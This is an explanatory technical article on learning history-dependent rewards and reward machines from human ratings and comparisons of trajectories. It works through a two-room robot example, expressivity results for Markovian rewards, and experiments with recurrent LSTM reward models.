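# Learning history-dependent rewards and reward machines from human judgments of trajectories

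## What does it mean for a reward to depend on history?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. In a video game, the reward can be the score. For many other tasks, nobody knows how to write down a suitable reward, so researchers learn one from people. A person watches the agent's behaviour and either gives it a score (a rating) or picks the better of two pieces of behaviour (a comparison).

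Most methods for learning rewards from human judgments assume that each moment of behaviour has a value fixed by the current situation and the agent's action, and that a trajectory's value is the sum of these values. But people's judgments often also depend on what happened earlier. A robot that brings coffee is helpful if someone asked for it a minute ago and a nuisance if nobody did, though the delivery looks the same. A history-dependent reward can take the earlier request into account.

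### From comparisons to a reward

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward function r(s, a), which gives a number for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history adds no information about the reward or what happens next. A reward that meets this condition is called a current-state, or Markovian, reward.

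A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, a trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode, and a segment is a shorter piece of a trajectory. The return of a trajectory is its total value, usually the sum of its per-step rewards. Many formulations also multiply later rewards by a discount factor so they count for less.

A reward model is a learned function that predicts reward or return. The standard recipe for fitting one to comparisons comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of segments from Atari games and simulated robots, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network assigned a number to each step, and the chance that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 was taken to be

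P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of those numbers over the two segments. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to infer the strength of players from the results of matches. Only the difference between the two returns matters, much as the difference between two Elo ratings predicts the result of a chess game.

Suppose the network gives the three steps of segment 1 the values 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the three steps of segment 2 the values 0, 1 and 0. The returns are 2 and 1, and the predicted chance that the person prefers segment 1 is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for a single comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the person chose segment 1 and 1.31 if the person chose segment 2. Minimizing the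 total loss over a set of comparisons makes the observed choices as likely as possible under the model, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random one time in ten, which would lower the 73% to about 71%.

The sum doesn't depend on the order of the steps, so shuffling the state-action pairs in segment 1 leaves its return at 2. The formula also has no discount factor, which Christiano and colleagues note could be read as treating the person as indifferent to when things happen within a segment.

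This was a choice of convenience from the start. In their Atari experiments, the same researchers let the reward depend on the last four observations, and they noted in a footnote that a recurrent neural network (one that carries a memory from step to step) could take the whole sequence as input. The plain version is still in use. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) presents the summed reward and the Bradley–Terry formula as the standard framework. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also asks people for the reasons behind their choices, but it still scores each step separately and aggregates the scores over a clip. *PrefMoE* (2026), however, associates the current-state reward with early methods and describes a shift towards models that process sequences, on the grounds that human preferences often depend on context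 over time.

### The two-room example

A robot waits in a corridor beside two rooms, A and B. Each episode has two steps, and in each step the robot enters one of the rooms, inspects it and returns to the corridor. A person wants both rooms inspected and does not care about the order. The four possible trajectories are AA, AB, BA and BB, where AB means a visit to A followed by a visit to B. The person values AB and BA at 1 and AA and BB at 0.

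The state records only that the robot is in the corridor, and the action is the choice of room. The worth of entering B on the second trip depends on where the robot went on the first. The state doesn't include that information, so no current-state reward can reproduce the person's ranking of the four trajectories.

The missing record hurts the robot's behaviour as well as its score. The state is the same before both trips, so a policy that depends only on the state picks room A with the same probability p each time. It covers both rooms with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half.

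### Adding a memory

The remedy is a memory variable. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, imagine a person who watches a trajectory from beginning to end while a hidden state h builds up. Each step first updates the hidden state by some function d and then pays a reward that may depend on the result:

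h' = d(h, s, a), reward = r(s, a, h').

The return is still a sum over steps, but a step no longer has a fixed value. In the two-room example, h is *none*, *A only*, *B only* or *both*. The function d adds the room just visited to this record, and the reward is 1 when the updated record is *both* and 0 otherwise.

Older definitions omit h and let the reward be any function of the sequence so far. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) defines it on sequences of states, and *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) defines it on sequences of states and actions. The hidden-state form is just as general, because h could be the entire history, but storing all of it would be wasteful. If the robot made twenty trips instead of two, there would be more than a million possible histories, yet four values of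 h would still be enough to tell whether it had seen both rooms.

Once h is available, we can treat the pair (s, h) as the state and apply ordinary methods again. This is called state augmentation. The reward now depends only on the current enlarged state and the action, and the enlarged process also satisfies the Markov condition because d computes the next h from the current h, s and a. In the two-room example, the robot can now distinguish "in the corridor, having seen only A" from "in the corridor, having seen nothing", so a policy that uses the enlarged state can visit both rooms every time.

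*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) introduced decision processes with history-dependent rewards and a method for converting them into ordinary ones. A designer specifies which behaviours deserve a reward in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences such as "eventually A, and never B before A". An algorithm then builds an equivalent Markov decision process with an enlarged set of states. The two processes are equivalent in that every enlarged state corresponds to one original state, the actions and their probabilities stay the same, and each possible sequence earns the same rewards in both. An optimal policy for the enlarged process therefore translates back into an optimal history-dependent policy for the original. Thiébaux and colleagues give a two-state example in which the agent earns a reward only the first time some condition p becomes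 true. The only memory needed is one extra bit that records whether p has been true before.

A follow-up paper, *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997), requires that the added variables be sufficient to determine the reward and that they can be updated from their own previous values and the ordinary state. Without the second requirement, a variable could determine today's reward but depend on last week's events for its value tomorrow, so the agent would still need to keep the history.

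Whether a reward is non-Markovian therefore depends on what the state records. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of a reward for bringing coffee that someone requested earlier and has not yet received, which is non-Markovian "if the state only records current requests and deliveries". If the state also records the outstanding request, the reward becomes Markovian. Similarly, in the two-room example, if the state had included the room the robot visited last, a reward of 1 for going to B after A, or to A after B, would have worked as a current-state reward for two trips.

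### Reward machines

A hidden state can be anything, including a long vector of numbers inside a neural network that nobody can interpret. A reward machine is the legible kind. It is a finite-state machine, meaning a device with a fixed list of possible states and a table of moves between them, and it emits rewards as it goes. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it by

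- a finite set of machine states, one of which is the starting state,
- a set of terminal states, which may be empty, where the task ends,
- a transition function, which gives the next machine state, and
- an output function, which gives the reward.

The machine reads event labels rather than the environment itself. An event label is the set of named facts true at a step, such as "in room A". A separate labelling function produces it from the old state, the action and the new state. In the general definition, each machine state outputs a reward function for the agent to use at that step. In a *simple* reward machine, each transition outputs a number, which is enough for the two rooms.

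The two-room machine starts in *none*. The label "in room A" moves it to *A only* and the label "in room B" moves it to *B only*, both with a reward of 0. From *A only*, another "in room A" leaves the machine where it is and gives a reward of 0, while "in room B" moves it to *both* and gives a reward of 1. The same holds from *B only* with the rooms exchanged. The state *both* is terminal. On the trajectory AB, the machine passes through *none*, *A only* and *both*, giving rewards of 0 and then 1. On AA, it moves from *none* to *A only* and stays there, giving a reward of 0 at each step. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a machine with nearly the same structure to reward a robot for collecting coffee and mail in either order and then taking them to an office.

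A machine state can also record that a rule has been broken. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) describes a car that, at each intersection, must stop for exactly one time unit if it is on an ordinary road and must not stop if it is on a priority road. Three machine states track whether the car is on a priority road, moving on an ordinary road or halted on one. Any violation moves the machine to a fourth state, from which it cannot reach any reward.

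A reward machine with one state can express any current-state reward. Adding states gives the machine more memory, but the number of states is finite, so it can distinguish histories only by patterns that a regular expression can describe. For example, it can check whether the robot has visited A at least three times, but not whether the robot has visited A and B equally often in episodes of unlimited length, because the difference between the two counts can exceed any fixed number of states.

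The labelling function is the other limit, and in practice it may matter more. If what the person wants depends on being in room B, but the list of named facts does not include "in room B", no arrangement of states will recover it. Xu and colleagues count a machine as encoding a reward if it gives the correct reward on every trajectory that can occur, so two machines can disagree about impossible label sequences and both be correct.

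### Facts the state omits, and the mind of the evaluator

History can affect a person's judgment in two ways. First, the person may see a relevant fact that the state description leaves out. In one of the test tasks that Early and colleagues built, an agent must collect a key by passing through one zone before a treasure zone gives any reward. The state contains only the agent's position, but anyone watching would know whether it had the key.

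History can also affect reward through the person's internal state. Early and colleagues mention the owner of an assistant robot, whose mood and needs vary from day to day, and the peak-end rule, the psychological finding that people rate an experience largely by its most intense moment and its ending instead of adding up every moment. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, build their model around such internal states. In their example, someone reading text written by a language model is amused by one passage and frustrated by the next. The reader's satisfaction at each point depends on both the text and that reaction. The reaction may be partly random, but to work out how good a policy is on average, one can replace it with its probability distribution given the history so far, which leaves a reward that depends only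 on observed events. Ordinary decision processes and reward machines are both special cases of their framework.

The mathematics is the same for both sources, as Early and colleagues observe. It requires that the hidden state depend on events without influencing them. In their task, for example, the key changes the treasure's value but doesn't open any doors. A person who grew annoyed with the robot and switched it off would break this condition, because the person's mood would then change what happens next.

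A person's memory does not reset when a new trajectory begins, but the hidden state h does. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) reports a user study with two robots in which participants gave the robot they saw first an average rating of 3.86 and the one they saw second 3.35. This is weak evidence of an order effect, because the ratings varied a good deal and the paper lists order only as a possible confounding factor. If the effect is real, a hidden state that resets with every trajectory will not capture it.

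The equations do not distinguish the two sources, but the difference matters for what an agent should do. A second evaluator of the two-room robot might not care whether both rooms get inspected but find it dull to watch the same room twice. This person would also rate AB and BA above AA and BB, and the same four-state machine would fit the ratings exactly. A robot trained on that machine would serve the first person's purpose, but for the second person it would only be less dull to watch. Early and colleagues raise the general question of whether an agent should maximise a reward that includes the evaluator's biases or one with the biases removed, and leave it to others. They hold that the reward model has to include the biases either way, because removing them also requires modelling them.

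The person does not report the hidden state in any of these cases. The learner sees only ratings or choices, and must infer from them what the memory contains and what the person values given that memory. One question is which preferences need a memory, and whether models with one predict real people better. Another is how to recover the hidden state, whether from ratings of whole episodes, from a fixed collection of comparisons, or by asking the person well-chosen questions. Even unlimited comparisons may not single out one reward, which is the problem of identifiability. A model that can use the whole past may also need many more judgments to train, and it has more opportunities to learn spurious features, which predict the judgments in the training data without causing them. These issues matter for the reward models used to train chatbots, which give a single score to a whole text, and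 for deciding whether a history-dependent reward is worth the added difficulty.

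## Which preferences can no current-state reward express?

A few lines of algebra show that no current-state reward fits the two-room preference. The state is the same before both trips, so such a reward has only two numbers to set: r(A) for visiting room A and r(B) for visiting room B. The four trajectories then have these returns:

- AA: 2r(A)
- AB and BA: r(A) + r(B)
- BB: 2r(B)

Ranking AB above AA requires r(A) + r(B) > 2r(A), so r(B) > r(A). Ranking AB above BB requires r(A) + r(B) > 2r(B), so r(A) > r(B), which contradicts the first requirement.

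Letting the reward vary with the time step does not help. If r₁ is the reward on the first trip and r₂ is the reward on the second, AB earns r₁(A) + r₂(B) and BA earns r₁(B) + r₂(A). Their total is r₁(A) + r₁(B) + r₂(A) + r₂(B), which is also the total for AA and BB, so AB and BA can't both beat AA and BB. Discounting fails too, because it is the special case in which r₂ is a fixed fraction of r₁.

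The equal totals also determine the closest fit. The person's values add up to 2 for AB and BA, and to 0 for AA and BB. An additive reward has to make these totals equal, and least squares does so by lowering the values of AB and BA by 0.5 and raising those of AA and BB by 0.5, so every trajectory gets 0.5. Fitting comparisons also makes all four returns equal if the training data contain each good-versus-bad pair equally often, because equal returns minimize the Bradley–Terry loss. The model then predicts every choice with a probability of 50%, however much data it has.

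### One good behaviour or the whole ranking

A designer who only wants the robot to inspect both rooms can give a reward of 1 for visiting room A on the first trip, 1 for visiting room B on the second, and 0 otherwise. AB then scores 2, AA and BB score 1, and BA scores 0. A robot that maximizes this reward will inspect both rooms, but BA scores lowest even though the person likes it as much as AB. If the robot found room A locked on its first trip and went to B instead, it would maximize its remaining reward by going to B again on the second.

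Whether a reward "expresses" a preference therefore depends on how much of the preference it must reproduce. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that a current-state reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal if that policy depends only on the state. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy and the reward must then order the imperfect ones. Learning from comparisons is another reason to require a full ranking, since many comparisons are between two imperfect trajectories.

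In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories. To express the first kind of task, a reward must make all acceptable policies tie for the highest expected return. To express the other two, it must make returns follow the stated order. For each definition, they proved that some task in some environment cannot be expressed by any current-state reward. In one example that works for all three definitions, an agent with two actions passes through two states and must use each action exactly once. This is the two-room problem with the trips recorded as separate states. In another example, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever it is, but the state records only its position.

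Requiring the reward to preserve ties creates further failures. Suppose a person wants at least one visit to room A and is indifferent among AA, AB and BA. If AA and AB earn the same total reward, the choice of room on the second trip can't affect the total. If AA and BA also earn the same, neither can the choice on the first trip, so BB must earn as much as the rest. Abel and colleagues also consider a looser criterion, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as all of them beat the unacceptable ones. A reward of 1 for A and 0 for B then works, but it ranks AA above AB and BA, even though the person is indifferent among them.

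### A test for whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists. It turns each required comparison into a linear inequality in the unknown reward values, with a margin ε by which the better return must exceed the worse one. A linear program, which can be solved efficiently, then finds the largest possible margin. In the two-room case, the inequalities include r(B) − r(A) ≥ ε and r(A) − r(B) ≥ ε. Adding them gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so ε cannot be positive and no suitable reward exists.

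For a set of acceptable policies, it is enough to check that every unacceptable policy differing from an acceptable one in exactly one state is worse than all the acceptable policies. Checking every unacceptable policy would take too long, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Improving any other unacceptable policy step by step until it is optimal must produce one of the checked policies along the way, so the original policy is also worse than every acceptable one.

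The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the task description. However, the problem becomes NP-hard (believed to have no efficient algorithm) if the rewards must come from a fixed finite list such as 0 and 1. The task description can also be long, because a full ranking covers every possible trajectory. Finally, the algorithm requires a written task description, whereas a reward learner has only a sample of judgments.

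The same researchers sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, using small random environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are a poor guide to what people want, but the result shows that failures also occur outside specially constructed examples.

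### What a sum of rewards assumes

In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) work out which properties a person's preferences need for a sum of rewards to represent them. They start from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which assumes that a person can compare any two gambles, that the comparisons are transitive, that any gamble ranked between two others is exactly as good as some mix of those two, and that mixing the same third gamble into two gambles, in the same proportion, never changes which is better. A person who meets these conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. When the outcomes are whole trajectories, each can have its own utility, so a utility function can represent the two-room preference. Each axiom they add restricts the form of that function.

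**Memorylessness** requires that a person's preference between two continuations from the same state not depend on what came before. The utility of a trajectory that begins with transition t and continues with τ must then have the form

u(tτ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ),

where m(t) is a positive multiplier. The two-room person violates this axiom, preferring B after a visit to A and A after a visit to B. The multiplier can't repair the violation, because a positive number can stretch or shrink the value of the second trip but can't reverse its order.

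**Additivity** is stronger than memorylessness. It requires that the past affect neither which option the person prefers nor how strongly they prefer it. This forces every multiplier to equal 1, which leaves the ordinary sum of rewards. Suppose a visit to A halved the value of whatever came next. The person would still prefer the same room on the second trip, so memorylessness could hold, but additivity would fail because the preference would be weaker after A. With two rooms, additivity also implies indifference between a coin flip over AB and BA and a coin flip over AA and BB, since both give an even chance of each room on each trip. Our evaluator values the first gamble at 1 and the second at 0, so additivity fails.

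**Path-obliviousness** is stronger still. It requires a trajectory's utility to depend only on its start and end states, as φ(end) − φ(start) for some function φ of states. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that this is reasonable for chess but not for figure skating. Every two-room trajectory starts and ends in the corridor, so all four would have zero utility.

These forms leave out the discount factor, although giving each episode a chance of ending early can imitate it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) covers discounting directly with an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same transition in front of two continuations multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1, which may depend on the transition. A current-state reward with a discount that can vary from step to step can express a set of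 preferences if and only if they satisfy this axiom and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

### What reward machines and temporal logic leave out

A reward machine solves the two-room problem, but it still can't express every objective. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the policy rankings each can produce. With discounting, a tiny change in a policy changes the expected reward from a reward machine only slightly, so a reward machine can't express some objectives whose value jumps after such a change.

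A robot that runs forever and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of entering room B on each trip will eventually enter it with probability 1. If its task is never to enter room B, its probability of success is therefore 0, and this jumps to 1 only when the chance per trip is exactly zero. Linear temporal logic can express this objective because it scores a policy by the probability that a formula comes true. A discounted reward machine would give nearly the same value to a robot with a 1-in-1,000 chance of entering and a robot with no chance.

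Temporal logic has a different weakness, because a formula is either true or false of a trajectory. "Eventually A and eventually B" captures the original two-room preference exactly. If the person also preferred AA to BB, a single formula could not separate the three levels of value. Subramani and colleagues point out that linear temporal logic can't strictly rank even three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, though current-state rewards often can.

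None of the three formalisms can express a preference for at least a 50% chance of success with indifference to any higher chance. Each assigns a number to every trajectory and averages them, so if success is worth anything, a 90% chance must be better than a 60% chance. More general formalisms can express such thresholds, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable to optimize in general. Their comparison also covers only policies that depend on the current state alone, so it excludes the memory-based policy that the two-room robot needs.

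### Several objectives, risk and possibility

We can also treat the two-room preference as a conflict between two objectives. One reward counts visits to A, another counts visits to B, and the value of a trajectory is the smaller count. Skalse and Abate prove that a single current-state reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if some weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. Apart from degenerate cases, a single current-state reward therefore cannot express maximizing the worst-performing objective, putting objectives in strict order of priority, counting how many reach a threshold, or maximizing one subject to a minimum on another.

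Their worst-objective rule takes the smaller of two *average* returns, which is not quite what the two-room person wants. A robot that picks a room at random on each trip averages one visit to A and one to B per episode, the same as a robot that always inspects both, but it misses a room in half of its episodes.

A risk-averse person may prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists usually model this by applying a concave function to the total reward, so that each extra unit counts for less as the total grows. The value of the next unit then depends on how much the agent has already collected, and Skalse and Abate show that no current-state reward can reproduce this effect. Adding a memory variable that holds the running total would supply the missing information.

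What Skalse and Abate call modal tasks depend on what the agent *could* have done, so giving the reward more memory is not enough to express them. Their example is the instruction that the agent should always be able to return to the start state. An agent can follow the same trajectory in two buildings even though only one has an unlocked way back, and any function of the trajectory would score both cases equally. Someone would have to work out the possible routes in each building and add that information.

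Some preferences can't be expressed by any reward function, even one that depends on the whole history. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, describe a person who ranks any plan with a chance of some unacceptable event below every plan without one. Expected reward can't represent this ranking, because a small enough chance of even a very bad outcome barely lowers it. They prove that an optimal policy still exists in any finite-length problem if the person can compare all plans, the comparisons are transitive, and mixing the same third outcome into two plans never makes the better one worse than the other. The first two conditions alone don't guarantee an optimal policy.

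Another of their examples uses a second criterion only to break exact ties in the first. In a finite problem, adding the second criterion to the first with a small enough weight would give the same optimal policies but still misrank some other policies. The lack of a reward function therefore hinders learning a person's full ranking more than it hinders finding one good policy.

### Who supplies the richer state?

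An obvious reply to the two-room proof is to add the last room visited to the state. Bowling and colleagues develop this reply in general. Given any utility u over histories, they define the reward for a new transition t after history h as the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

Over an episode, these changes add up to the utility of the whole history. In the two-room case, the utility stays at 0 until the robot has seen both rooms and then becomes 1, so this rule gives the same rewards as the reward machine. They explain Abel and colleagues' two-action example as a violation of temporal γ-indifference and note that constructing a new state in a simple way resolves it.

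This is mathematically correct, but someone has to choose the state. A designer who knows that the last room matters can add it by hand. In reward learning, though, part of the learner's task is to find out what matters to the person. Using the whole history avoids the choice but makes learning much harder, because if every history has its own value, comparing two of them gives no information about the others. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may require complete memory and may be impossible for a bounded agent to compute. Abel and colleagues give the growth in the number of histories as one reason for studying current-state rewards.

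Bowling and colleagues also consider a designer who observes more than the agent and sends it the reward. The two-room robot would then receive the correct rewards but still not know which room to visit next. A human designer would also have to watch every training episode, which a learned reward model is meant to avoid. Enriching the state therefore resolves the objection when the designer already knows what to include. Otherwise, the learner must infer a compact memory from the judgments.

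### How close can a current-state reward get?

A current-state reward might still be good enough if its errors are small. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, give a way to calculate the error. Starting from a complete ranking of trajectories, they search at the same time for a utility u that respects the ranking and a reward r with one value for each time step, state and action. They minimize

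‖u − Br‖²,

where B is a table of zeros and ones that records what happens in each trajectory, so that Br is the list of returns. The best trajectory must have utility 1, the worst must have utility 0, and neighbours in the ranking must differ by at least a chosen gap. This is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve. Its minimum, η*, is the remaining squared error, and it is zero when a reward fits exactly.

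The resulting loss in performance is at most 2√η*, or 2√(mη*) when some trajectories are incomparable and the ranking needs m separate utilities. The factor of 2 arises because the fitted reward can overestimate the value of the selected policy and underestimate that of the truly best one, each by at most the largest error on any trajectory.

In the two-room case, tied trajectories must have equal utility, so u is fixed at 1 for AB and BA and 0 for AA and BB. The fitted returns are all 0.5, so each error is 0.5. Summing the four squared errors gives η* = 4 × 0.25 = 1 and a bound of 2, which is useless when utilities only run from 0 to 1. Twice the largest single error is 1. The robot loses that much utility if it visits room A twice, which the fitted reward gives it no reason to avoid.

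Drago and colleagues bound a less strict loss, which compares each truly optimal policy with the *closest* policy that is optimal under the fitted reward. Here every policy is optimal under the fitted reward, including the truly optimal ones, so this loss is zero. When the fitted reward produces ties, a small loss by this measure does not guarantee that the robot will behave well.

The program also chooses the utility that is easiest to fit, which may not be the person's own. Different utilities can match the same ranking but lead to different best policies. Suppose the ranking is AB, BA, AA, BB, with a minimum gap of 0.1. The program can give BA and AA utilities of 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.2 and 0.1, and η* is about 0.30 in both cases. The fitted reward makes AA the best trajectory with the first pair of utilities and AB the best with the second.

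## How does a recurrent reward model learn from ratings of whole episodes?

A reward that depends only on the current state can't fit the two-room preference. Adding a hidden state makes a fit possible, but the learner has to discover that state from ratings alone. Each rating covers a whole episode, so it doesn't show which steps deserved credit or which earlier events the person took into account. Early and colleagues train a recurrent neural network on such ratings, then give the agent both the learned reward and the learned hidden state.

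### Multiple instance learning

Their method borrows from multiple instance learning, a kind of machine learning in which each label applies to a group of items, called a bag, and the items are called instances. In the standard version, as *SafeMIL* (2025) defines it, each label is positive or negative, and a bag is positive if it contains at least one positive instance. For example, a doctor might label a microscope image as cancerous without marking the cancerous patches. From many labelled images, an algorithm can learn to recognize those patches.

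Early and colleagues treat a trajectory as a bag, each state-action pair as an instance, and the return as the bag's label. The label is now a number, the sum of the rewards at each step. The instances are also ordered and affect each other's value, since visiting room A changes the value of a later visit to room B.

Given rated trajectories with returns G₁, G₂ and so on, training minimizes the squared error

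Σᵢ (Gᵢ − Σₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ, ĥₜ₊₁))², where ĥₜ₊₁ = d̂(ĥₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

The outer sum runs over trajectories and the inner sum over the steps of trajectory i. The hats mark what the network learns: the reward function r̂, the update rule d̂ and the starting value ĥ₀ of the hidden state. Training uses the error in the predicted return to correct each step's predicted reward and, through the chain of hidden states, what the network stores at earlier steps.

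In the two-room example, a network that stored nothing after the first trip would have a total squared error of at least 1 over the four trajectories. A network can get a lower error only by storing something different after A than after B. Minimizing the error therefore makes the network store which room it visited first, even though nobody specified that the first room matters.

### Four ways to build the network

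Early and colleagues compare four designs. Each begins with a feature extractor, which turns a state-action pair into a vector, and ends with a head network, which outputs a single number. The simplest has no memory, so it is an ordinary current-state reward model.

The other three contain a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much old content to keep in memory and how much new content to write. Its memory vector serves as the hidden state, and the gates serve as the update rule. Early and colleagues preferred an LSTM to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, because a transformer uses earlier parts of the sequence directly and has no hidden state to carry forward.

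**The return-only LSTM** reads the whole trajectory, and the head converts the final hidden state into a predicted return. It can represent history, but it gives no reward for individual steps, which an agent needs in order to learn which actions helped. Early and colleagues recover step rewards afterwards by applying the head to the hidden state after every step. They treat each output ĝₜ as the return so far and take differences:

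r̂ₜ = ĝₜ − ĝₜ₋₁, with ĝ₀ = 0.

The differences add up to the predicted return because the intermediate terms cancel. However, training uses only the output at the end of an episode. No two-room episode ends after one trip, so the output after a visit to A could be 5 without affecting the loss. The step rewards for AB would then be 5 and −4. They add up to the correct return of 1, but an agent would have trouble learning from such large swings, especially if it discounts later rewards.

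*RUDDER* (2018) had already used differences of this kind to spread a delayed reward over earlier steps. According to *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), its LSTM is also trained with a loss that compares the prediction after every step with the final return. If the two-room robot chose rooms at random, this extra loss would bring the prediction after A to 0.5, because half of the continuations earn 1. The two steps of AB would then get rewards of 0.5 and 0.5, and the two steps of AA would get 0.5 and −0.5. Early and colleagues' version doesn't apply this loss to intermediate predictions.

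**The step-reward LSTM** has nearly the same structure, but its head outputs each step's reward, and the model adds these rewards to predict the return. An erratic value in the middle of an episode now changes the prediction, so training corrects it unless errors at other steps cancel it. This can happen because ratings do not fully determine how a return divides among steps, which is part of the identifiability problem.

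**The skip-connection LSTM** also passes the current step's features directly to the head, so its hidden state only has to store the relevant history. In the other two LSTMs, the head receives only the hidden state, which must therefore hold both the history and the details of the current step. This is difficult when the hidden state has only two numbers, because the agent's position already takes up two.

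### Five tasks with simulated ratings

Early and colleagues first tested the designs on small artificial datasets. In one, each step shows a number and the position of a switch, and the reward equals the number if the switch is on. In another, the reward rule is the same, but instead of the switch's position, each step shows whether someone pressed the switch, which flips it. The memoryless network learned the first task but failed the second, which requires keeping track of the switch's position.

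The main experiments used five tasks. A program calculated every rating exactly from a reward formula, so no people took part. In four of the tasks, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps, and the state contains only its position:

- **Timer:** a treasure zone costs 1 point per step for the first 50 steps and pays 1 point per step after that.
- **Moving:** the treasure zone always pays 1 point per step, but it slides from side to side.
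- **Key:** the treasure zone pays 1 point per step, but only after the agent has visited a key zone.
- **Charger:** each step in a charging zone adds 0.02 to a charge level, up to a maximum of 1, and each step in the treasure zone pays the current charge level.

In Charger, the agent must divide its time between charging and collecting treasure. If travel took no time, charging for n steps and spending the rest in the treasure zone would earn 0.02n(100 − n) for n up to 50. The highest return would be 50, at n = 50.

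The fifth task modifies Lunar Lander, a standard test in which an agent controls a landing craft. The craft must spend 50 steps on the landing pad, then take off and hover in a target zone until step 500. The state includes the craft's position, speed, tilt and whether its legs touch the ground, but not how long it has been on the pad.

For each of the first four tasks, the researchers generated trajectories from random actions and kept 5,000 of them, limiting how many could have similar outcomes. Random actions would have taken too long to produce a varied dataset for Lunar Lander, so the researchers used 9,762 trajectories from agents trained on the true reward.

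These choices made the learning problem easier than it would be with real people. The filter for Charger, for instance, sorted trajectories by the average charge level in the treasure zone, which is the information the model had to discover. The researchers also fixed the hidden state at two dimensions because they knew two numbers were enough for every task. Someone collecting ratings from people would usually not know which outcomes to balance or how large a memory to allow.

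### How well did the models recover the reward?

The mean squared errors in the predicted return were as follows.

| Task | Memoryless | Return-only LSTM | Step-reward LSTM | Skip-connection LSTM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Timer | 130.8 | 3.15 | 7.31 | 0.61 |
| Moving | 22.24 | 13.04 | 11.13 | 5.31 |
| Key | 7.76 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Charger | 7.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Lunar Lander | 2.30 | 0.42 | 1.22 | 0.50 |

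All three LSTMs had lower return errors than the memoryless network on every task. Taking square roots to convert the errors back into points gives a typical error on Timer of about 11 points without memory and 0.8 with the skip connection. The return-only LSTM had the lowest return error on Key and Lunar Lander, but its lead over the skip-connection LSTM on Key was smaller than the standard error of either result.

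The errors in the predicted step rewards show a different pattern.

| Task | Memoryless | Return-only LSTM | Step-reward LSTM | Skip-connection LSTM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Timer | 0.217 | 101.8 | 0.263 | 0.073 |
| Moving | 0.068 | 3.033 | 0.069 | 0.026 |
| Key | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Charger | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Lunar Lander (× 10⁻⁵) | 7.48 | 120.2 | 9.34 | 7.37 |

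On Timer, the return-only LSTM predicted returns fairly well, but its mean squared error on step rewards was about 100, even though every true step reward is between -1 and 1. Early and colleagues attribute this error to training that never computes step rewards.

The memoryless network had slightly lower step errors than the plain step-reward LSTM on Timer, Moving and Lunar Lander, but much larger return errors. This can happen because small errors in the same direction add up over an episode. A model that overestimates the reward by 0.1 at each of 100 steps has a mean squared step error of 0.01, but its predicted return is 10 points too high, a squared error of 100. A model can therefore have a low step error even when it fails badly at tracking history.

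The Lunar Lander results need more caution. The step and return errors are measured on rewards divided by 100, so they are not comparable with those for the other tasks. They are also averages over the best five of ten training runs, because most of the other five got stuck at a return error of about 2.1, close to the memoryless network's result. Early and colleagues chose the best runs by their step errors, which requires knowing the true rewards. With human ratings, one could instead identify stuck runs by their return errors.

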